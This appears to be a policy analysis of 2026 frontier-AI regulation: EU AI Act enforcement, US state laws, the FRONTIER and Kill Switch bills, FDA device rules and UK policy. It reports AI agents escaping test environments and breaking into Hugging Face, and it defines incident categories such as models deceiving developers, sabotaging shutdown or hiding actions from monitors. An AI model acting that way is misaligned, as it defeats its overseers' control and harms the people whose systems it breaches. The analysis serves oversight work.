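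Some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. Virkkunen said the Commission had left some providers out of the safety requests because it had already been in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

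The Commission then turned to the break-ins at outside companies. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reported that both companies had told the Commission about their July incidents before the public learned of them. But on 6 November, the AI Office sent them more questions because it still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and Virkkunen said that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Office asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

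The Commission now plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. It has confirmed only the requests for information.

Such proceedings would have to settle whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the Act does not apply during testing but does apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. That distinction is sensible, but it is not clearly in the text of the exemption. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape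 hardly counts as such testing because nobody planned it.

The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development". This duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Bloomberg's sources also describe the incidents as a possible failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also gives no protection if the escaped model was already on sale.

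If the courts read the exemption broadly, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months before any European safety duty applied to it. If they accept the Commission's reading, the Act would cover at least some accidents during development, but only after a model had escaped.

### What the Omnibus postponed and added

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) left the duties for models in place but postponed most of the rules for high-risk uses. The rules for listed uses such as hiring and education were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

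The delay weakens the Act because its rules for models and its rules for finished products depend on each other. The maker of the hiring software is entitled to documentation from OpenAI, but until December 2027 the maker has no duty under the Act to check the finished product for bias before selling it. Bias in one company's software would rarely be widespread enough to count as a systemic risk, so the rules for models usually would not cover it either. Employment and data protection law still apply, but they often depend on a rejected applicant suspecting that something went wrong.

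Regulators also lose information about how general-purpose models fail in hospitals, schools and workplaces. The makers of high-risk systems will eventually have to provide it by monitoring their systems in use and reporting serious incidents. Until then, the AI Office must rely more on the models' developers for this kind of evidence.

A provider that lawfully puts a system on the market before the new date can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the high-risk rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The advantage may be brief for products that use general-purpose models, since their makers update them often.

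The Omnibus also added a prohibition, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate such material and whose provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The provider of a general-purpose image generator can therefore break the law by leaving out safeguards, even if it never intended the product for this use.

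Finally, the Omnibus widened the AI Office's responsibility for finished systems. The Office now supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for these systems, but not for the models. For example, the Office could seek to inspect OpenAI's European offices when investigating ChatGPT, but would have to rely on requests for information and access when investigating the model behind it. Christoph warns that the extra responsibilities will also stretch a small staff further.

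### Is the Act too heavy or too weak?

The Omnibus is good evidence that the Act has burdened companies. Its legislators acknowledge that compliance has been "heavier than expected", and that keeping the original date for high-risk systems could have raised costs significantly. But they give no figure, and they blame the missing standards and authorities more than the requirements. A company that has to comply before anyone has told it how will spend more on lawyers without making its product much safer.

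The case is weaker for the systemic-risk rules. The largest developers had safety frameworks, tested for dangerous capabilities and published reports before the Code existed. The Code adds paperwork and outside scrutiny, but complying probably costs little compared with training a frontier model. The burden could be more serious for a smaller European developer that crosses the compute threshold without a large safety team.

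Delayed releases are also weak evidence against the Act, because the best-known cases involved other laws. Google launched its Bard chatbot late in the EU in 2023 after questions from the Irish data protection regulator. In 2024 Apple held back some AI features and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. These delays harmed European users, but repealing the AI Act would not have prevented them.

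Companies have complied unevenly with the simpler duties. A year after Article 53 began to apply, more than 30 had not published the required summary of their training content. Some may have found the summary difficult to write, and others may have ignored the duty because the Commission could not yet fine them. Models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

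The charge that the Act is too weak to stop a dangerous model is more convincing. A provider does not need permission to release a model, even one it considers dangerous. Virkkunen said in October that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Act contains no such rule. OpenAI could release Astra, which it had rated Critical in cybersecurity, without the Commission's approval.

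Enforcement is also slower than development. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first warning about it. The AI Office sent its first requests during those weeks and its follow-up questions about the summer's incidents two months after the release. This is quick for a regulator. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings within months, but Christoph notes that none of those cases led to a fine in the first year.

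The Commission could act faster in an emergency, but a recall would stop only some dangers. It would not remove copies of a model already downloaded, or prevent an agent from escaping a test environment in California. The threat of losing European customers might still persuade a developer to improve its safeguards everywhere, but using that threat would strain relations with the United States. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay a very big price.

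The most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. In an open letter to EU leaders, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell therefore call for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about training compute and test results. The Commission could do much of this under Article 92, which already allows it to test a model with outside experts. It would need more staff and willing experts, and it would have to start evaluating models before an incident prompted it to.

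## American state laws and the proposed FRONTIER Act

No American official has the powers over frontier models that the European Commission gained in August 2026. States have legislated first, mostly by requiring developers to disclose what they do. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace some of those state rules with a national system of reports, audits and emergency orders. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). News of the Hugging Face break-in broke the same week.

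### From disclosure to audits in the states

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers. Commitments in a safety framework used to be voluntary, but the state's attorney general can now seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks them. The developer still writes the framework, and the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its conduct.

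New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, though developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, goes further than either by requiring outside audits of large developers. Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will stop a training run if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, as OpenAI expected of its staff after the July break-in. An auditor with access to the logs can check whether staff keep that promise, which someone reading the framework online cannot do, but the auditor has no grounds to object if 30 minutes is too long.

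Other states have found it harder to pass such laws. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to say it was "categorically opposed". Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah lawmakers are now considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their auditors. The FRONTIER Act raises the same conflict-of-interest problem on a larger scale.

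### What counts as a catastrophe

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Help with a weapon counts only if that help is not publicly available. A model's conduct without meaningful human oversight counts only if it is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Harm from a model that evades its developer's or user's control also counts.

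A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The bill also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful military operation would fall outside the definition no matter how many people it killed.

Developers have to report a wider class of events, which the bill calls critical safety incidents. These include theft of a model's weights (the parameters that training adjusts), loss of control of a model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. Loss of control is reportable regardless of how much harm it causes. The Hugging Face break-in would therefore have been reportable if the models involved were above the compute threshold, even though it killed nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage.

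### Duties tier by tier

Each tier of developer takes on the duties of the tier below it and adds its own.

| Developer | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A public report with each new or substantially modified model; incident reports within 72 hours | None |
| Large frontier developer | A public safety framework; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; annual registration | A yearly audit of whether the developer followed its framework |
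| Very large frontier developer | Written responses to a verifier's findings; public versions of its assessments | An assessment at least every six months of whether the framework and safeguards are adequate |

The model report must describe intended uses, restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the developer's framework. A developer can black out trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must explain why and send the full version to the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

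A large developer must give its yearly auditor access to staff, systems and unredacted records. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer can still change the framework it is audited against, but must publish a justification within 30 days if the change is significant. Anthropic could have dropped its promise to pause unilaterally under this rule, since it gave its reasons at the time. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which might stop some changes, but the bill does not require a framework to include a promise to pause.

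At the top tier, a licensed independent verification organization must judge whether the developer's safeguards meet the bill's standard for weighing benefits against risks. King, who supports the bill, compares the two checks to marking an essay. A marker can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but needs much longer to decide whether the argument is sound.

The bill does not require a developer to wait for the verifier before releasing a model. A dangerous model could therefore reach customers between six-monthly reports, as Astra might have done. The bill partly addresses this by requiring a supplemental report within seven days if the verifier decides that new capabilities have overturned an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary can also demand an extra assessment at any time.

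### From an adverse finding to an emergency order

If a verifier finds, for example, that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, it recommends corrections in a report sent to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The developer must pass the opinion to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

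The bill is surprisingly weak here because it sets no penalty for leaving an inadequate safeguard in place. It does set penalties of up to $1 million a day for a developer that refuses access, misses these deadlines or misrepresents the facts. The Under Secretary must write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, which might close the gap, although the penalty clause does not mention breaches of those rules. A developer could arguably describe a weak plan honestly and on time, receive a bad opinion, and carry on. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

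If the verifier decides that the weakness poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The bill does not require the Secretary to act on the referral and sets no deadline for doing so. The Secretary can also act without a referral.

The bill does not make clear how serious the danger must be before the Secretary can act. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Under a literal reading, any model that carries such a chance today presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the disaster is years away. A court might well reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent" almost redundant. Congress could resolve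 the ambiguity by requiring that the harm be likely within a stated period.

The Secretary starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this step if there is no time. In the timetable below, day 0 is the day the developer receives the order.

| Day | Step |
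|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Latest day for the Secretary to send a copy to Congress, if it was issued on day 0 |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer asked on day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

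A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding based on the current facts. The developer can apply to have the order lifted and must receive an answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order once the danger is no longer imminent.

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. But the Secretary also makes the decision, so the developer is in effect appealing to the official who issued the order. No court can review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington and appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The court can overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays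 in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

These rules could keep a company's main product off the market for six weeks before any judge considers the evidence. That would seriously harm the company if the Secretary is wrong or is using the power to punish it for some other reason. The delay is easier to defend if the danger is real, because a lawsuit over a model that might help someone release a pathogen could otherwise last longer than the danger.

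The timetable could also let a developer resume work even though the danger had not changed. The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so the restriction would lapse if the department missed the deadline. The bill makes this section the only means by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

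Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face up to ten years in prison. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless it provides otherwise, later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds anyone who knowingly acts with the developer, but probably not a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, so an order covering an open model might come too late.

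### Verifiers that developers choose and pay

The case for private verifiers is that methods for testing AI change faster than statutes or regulations. The bill sets a goal and lets competing organisations work out how to test whether it is met. A competitive market might also attract engineers who would not work for a government salary. King traces this approach to an April 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark.

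However, each very large developer would choose and pay its own verifier. King argues that verifiers will compete on quality because no developer wants one known for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is true, but a lenient verifier can also be fast, competent and cheap. Only a handful of developers are this large, so both sides would know that losing one client could ruin a verifier.

Licensing gives verifiers a reason to be strict and to report the problems they find. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to fall short, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out. This incentive works only if someone later discovers what the verifier missed, and with catastrophic risks that might not happen until the catastrophe occurs. The Under Secretary's power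 to order a second assessment is a better safeguard because it can expose lax work before anyone is hurt. Having the Under Secretary assign verifiers and collect their fees from developers would be better still, because it would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier.

Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said at the panel Keith covered that lawmakers first have to define what an AI audit measures. A compliance auditor can work from the published framework, but a verifier has to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh a danger that nobody can measure reliably. Two honest verifiers could disagree, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one.

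The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits. If a model causes a catastrophe after a licensed verifier has assessed it, victims can sue the verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by its wilful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its legal obligations and the official guidance cannot be found to have committed wilful misconduct. Even if the verifier had lied, a company that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack could not sue it.

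Some protection for verifiers makes sense, because a small organisation could never pay for a disaster on this scale and might not find an insurer. Without it, there might be no verifiers. But that doesn't justify this much immunity. Congress could cap damages, or require verifiers to carry a set amount of insurance, and leave them liable for ordinary carelessness up to that limit. An insurer could then lose money if the verifier did its job badly. The immunity does not cover the developer, so victims could still sue it under ordinary law.

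### A new office with a great deal to do

Most of this system depends on the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill creates the post in one sentence of its definitions and lets the Secretary of Commerce fill it without a Senate vote. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for frameworks, verifiers and deciding which changes to a model are substantial. Confidential channels for reporting incidents and risks would have to be set up in the same period. The bill authorises no budget for this work, and the only fees it provides for would cover the cost of developers' annual registration.

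The Great American AI Act, the much longer draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, gave the verification work to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation. King notes that the draft also authorised $100 million a year for the center through fiscal year 2029. King wants Congress to fund the center's technical work separately, so that it can supply testing methods while other officials license and enforce. Better methods would help, but staff would still have to read the reports, investigate the verifiers and advise the Secretary during an emergency. The European AI Office is already short of people for similar work.

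A very large developer does not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first suitable one. Any delay in licensing would therefore delay the assessments, and they would never begin if no verifier were licensed. If the Under Secretary finished the rules on time and licensed a verifier the same day, developers would have about 18 months from the law's passage to hire one. The first assessment could come six months later, two years after passage, though the law is meant for a technology that changes every few months.

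### Which state laws would survive

Section 9 of the proposed FRONTIER Act, which restricts state law, would take effect as soon as the bill became law, so states could lose their own safeguards before the federal ones existed. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their replacements are ready. That change would add little burden for developers, since they already comply with California's law.

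The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June, contains a broader pre-emption that many people confuse with this one. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would have displaced state laws on how developers build models, including California's requirement to publish summaries of training data. Roll Call (2026) quoted Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying that the draft would turn a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. In a letter of 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft.

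| | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act as introduced, July | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Laws on how developers build models | New duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Only laws less protective than the federal one |
| How long | Three years, unless Congress renews it | No end date | Full text not yet released |

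The July bill leaves states free to regulate the companies and people who use AI, to protect children, to set rules for their own purchases, and to apply general laws that do not target AI developers. California's training-data law would probably survive because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. But the narrower restriction would be permanent. At the December panel, Fiefia complained about the earlier draft's time limit, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". That complaint applies more strongly to a permanent restriction.

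The July bill's effect on existing state laws is also uncertain. No state could "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" in the three areas. King reads this as a limit on new state laws, which would leave SB 53 unaffected. But the word "enforce" would be redundant if the ban covered only laws that states could not adopt, which suggests that existing laws are covered too. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the section matches pre-emption to the functions that the federal law would take over, and the sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those displaced. If Congress intends to displace those laws, it should name them in the bill.

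The July bill also omits the June draft's whistleblower protections for employees, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. This is slightly too strong, because any member of the public could confidentially report a critical safety incident. But an employee who did so could still be fired for it unless state law protected them. California's whistleblower rules may be the best protection left, because they do not clearly fall within the three pre-empted areas.

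Supporters reply that fifty sets of rules would duplicate work and might contradict one another. Schruers cites online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it, and warns that such conflicts are hardest on small businesses. CCIA's chief economist has estimated that pre-empting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on CCIA's assumptions.

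The argument is reasonable for AI regulation in general but fairly weak for this bill. The frontier laws in California and New York place their main duties on very large companies, which can afford to file similar reports in several states. Conflicting requirements would be more serious, for example if one state required a developer to publish a security test that another required it to keep secret. Congress could resolve this by overriding state rules that conflict with federal ones.

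Trahan proposed something close to this on 19 November. Under "floor preemption", state laws more protective than the federal law would stand and weaker ones would be preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which laws are more protective. Deadlines are easy to compare. The federal 72 hours for reporting an incident is stricter than California's 15 days and the same as New York's. The comparison is harder if a state gives developers a week to report but makes them disclose much more. The question would be simpler if Congress required laws to be compared one duty at a time, or named an official to compare them.

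Meanwhile, the Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that would treat some of those laws as pre-empted. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that neither the President nor the commission has the power to do this. Butler is surely right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, but pressure can still work, as it did in Utah.

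### The Kill Switch Act and Executive Order 14409

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give emergency powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, developers would have to keep the technical means to cut off users, disable particular abilities, reduce a system's computing power or shut the system down, and would have to take these steps when ordered.

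| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency |
| What allows it | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | An incident such as sabotaging a shutdown or hiding actions from monitors, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
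| Duty to build a way to shut down | None explicit | Yes |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The Kill Switch Act can apply at a much lower level of harm, and sometimes before any harm occurs, but only after something has gone wrong. The FRONTIER Act allows the government to act on a prediction. For example, a test showing that a model could help make a pathogen might justify an order from the Commerce Department under the FRONTIER Act, but it would not by itself count as a loss of control under the Kill Switch Act.

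The definitions may leave out the kind of model that prompted the Kill Switch Act. They cover a company only if it offers the system to outside users and earns at least $500 million a year from it. Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power* reports that at least one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. The department could perhaps fix this in its required annual revision of the definitions, but it would be simpler for Congress to include internal use in the bill.

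Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Thierer also warns that companies might do only what the official standard requires instead of competing on safety. The point about speed is good, because an agent can do a lot of damage before an official has consulted two other departments. But the company would have the same switch and could use it within minutes, so the duty to build and maintain it may matter more than the government's power to order the company to use it. The second objection applies to almost any minimum standard, and is strongest where companies would otherwise have done more.

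If Congress passed both bills as they stand, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only federal way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, unless another law expressly referred to that section. A developer could therefore argue in court that a shutdown order from Homeland Security was unenforceable, a problem Congress could solve by adding a cross-reference to the other bill.

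In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which allows the government to conduct voluntary reviews of the national security risks of the most advanced systems before their public release. These reviews come at a better time than the FRONTIER Act's assessments, because a developer can still change the model before customers have it. Government experts may also know about threats that the company does not. But a developer can decline the review, or take part and release the model regardless of the findings, and the companies most likely to cooperate are those that were already testing carefully.

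### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any that have not passed by then must be reintroduced. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the act, wanted the committee to amend it in September to add rules on containing models during tests. By mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan was still rewriting the bill in late November.

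Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lieu plans to push the Kill Switch Act again. Moran, its Republican sponsor, will help lead a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety.

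The Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own. In the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes required to end a filibuster. If the President vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override the veto, assuming everyone voted and no Democrat defected. The White House asked in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and its letter on the Utah bill suggests it would resist a federal law that left stricter state laws standing.

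Floor pre-emption may therefore improve the FRONTIER Act but make it less likely to pass. A single national standard was the July version's main concession to Republicans and the industry in return for audits and emergency powers. If stronger state laws survive, developers would have to meet federal duties as well as state ones. A compromise might displace only the state reporting rules that duplicate federal ones, and only once the federal system is running. Encode's Nathan Calvin and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI both criticised the June draft but praised the July bill, so a narrower bargain has some support.

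At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, Butler did not expect one, and Schruers expected only some progress. States may act sooner. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and legislators there can copy SB 53 or add an audit requirement, as Illinois did.

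## Regulation by sector and use

Existing laws cover much of what American companies do with AI, although Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI. The law firm McGuireWoods expects courts and regulators to keep judging hospitals and lenders mainly by their own decisions, controls and public statements, whatever software they use.

### The case for regulating uses

Harm depends heavily on use, so a rule based only on the model would be too strict for writing fantasy stories or too lax for calculating drug doses. The EU's list of high-risk uses follows this reasoning, as do the economic models in which it is better to keep a risky technology out of the most vulnerable sectors.

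Existing regulators also know their fields. Medical reviewers know which scan-reading errors delay treatment, and bank examiners know how a lender might disguise discrimination. These agencies already have inspectors and legal powers, which a new AI regulator would take years to acquire.

General rules can also burden harmless products. Suppose 1,000 companies build products on one model, and only 20 of the products could seriously hurt anyone. If an assessment costs $200,000, assessing every product costs $200 million, while assessing only the 20 dangerous ones costs $4 million. But if the danger comes from the model, one thorough assessment of its developer might cost less than either.

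### How the FDA reviews AI medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States. It authorised its first AI device in 1995 and has now authorised more than 1,500, according to MedTech Dive. None uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

The FDA's device rules cover software only if its intended purpose makes it a medical device. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) lists the kinds of software that Congress has excluded. The same general-purpose model could power some products that the rules cover and others that they don't.

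| Product built on the model | Is it a medical device? |
|---|---|
| Writes a hospital's insurance paperwork | No, it is administrative support |
| Encourages people to exercise | No, if the purpose is unrelated to any disease |
| Suggests treatments to a doctor | No, if the doctor can independently review the basis for the suggestion and the software meets the other criteria |
| Looks for signs of a stroke on a brain scan | Yes |
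| Changes a patient's insulin dose by itself | Yes |

The FDA relaxed its policy on the third type in 2026. According to National Law Review, the agency would not enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider, if the software meets the remaining criteria.

Because review depends on a product's intended use, a company may be able to avoid it by disclaiming any medical purpose. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health, which it launched in January 2026, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but patients can use it for both. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in August, but it does not settle which functions count as medical devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

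The evidence required depends on the device's risk. Most AI devices are in the middle risk class, and their makers must usually show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The maker of stroke software might run it on stored scans with known diagnoses and compare its mistakes with those of an earlier product. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can take a separate route called De Novo. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Makers in every class must follow quality rules and report adverse events.

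This system is designed for devices that stay much the same after review, so significant changes generally need a new submission. AI makers want to retrain their products, so in 2022 Congress authorised "predetermined change control plans". Suppose the stroke software works badly with a new brand of scanner. The maker's plan could specify in advance how it will retrain the software on images from new scanners, how it will test the new version, and what score that version must reach. If the new version passes and remains safe and effective, the maker can release it without another submission. A version that also looked for tumours would need a new review. A regulator with expertise in its field can still be slow. The FDA proposed such plans in 2019 and finished its guidance on them for AI devices in August 2025.

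Devices built on another company's general-purpose model are harder to fit into this system, because the model's developer can change it without consulting the device's maker. The discussion paper would hold the maker responsible for the finished device, and asks what contracts or technical controls could deal with updates. The maker could insist on a fixed version of the model, but could use it only as long as the developer keeps it running. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that makers may have to monitor the underlying model for declining performance.

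Testing is also harder. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the FDA's concern that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large" for traditional testing. The FDA suggests a "competency assessment" inspired by doctors' training, which would combine benchmark tests with clinical confirmation before the device reaches patients. But medical examiners can trust an exam that samples a small part of a doctor's knowledge because they have long experience of how people who pass it later perform. They have much less experience with models, which can answer a hard question correctly and then fail an easy one.

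Under the paper's framework, risk rises with the software's autonomy and with the consequences of a wrong output. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if it monitored the product more closely afterwards. That would be reasonable for a tool whose errors a doctor will probably notice, but much less so for one that acts alone on a patient at home.

The FDA suggests that developers could give reviewers some view of the underlying model by voluntarily filing confidential information about it, which device makers could then cite with permission. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A developer with little interest in medicine could decline to file, and the device's maker would then have to prove safety without knowing how the model was trained. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of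 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that none of this is guidance yet, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

### A lender's duty to give reasons

American lending law affects AI without an approval process. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender that rejects a consumer must normally notify them within 30 days and either give the main specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

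A language model can write a plausible reason for a rejection, but that may not be why it rejected the applicant. A lender that cannot find out the real reason cannot lawfully let the model decide. It could still use the model to read payslips and pass the figures to a conventional scoring system. Although the rule never mentions AI, it limits a dangerous use while still allowing a useful one. Its weakness is that rejected applicants cannot tell a true reason from an invented one, so enforcement depends on examiners inspecting the lender.

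### The United Kingdom's promised law

The United Kingdom bases its whole approach on existing regulators. A 2023 government white paper gave them five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no movement on a bill under the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In September 2026 a government spokesperson conceded that existing rules might not always be enough, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026).

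Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists who test frontier models. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament in October that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). But the institute has no legal right to test anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration blocked testers outside the United States from accessing frontier models. The institute has since resumed testing models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

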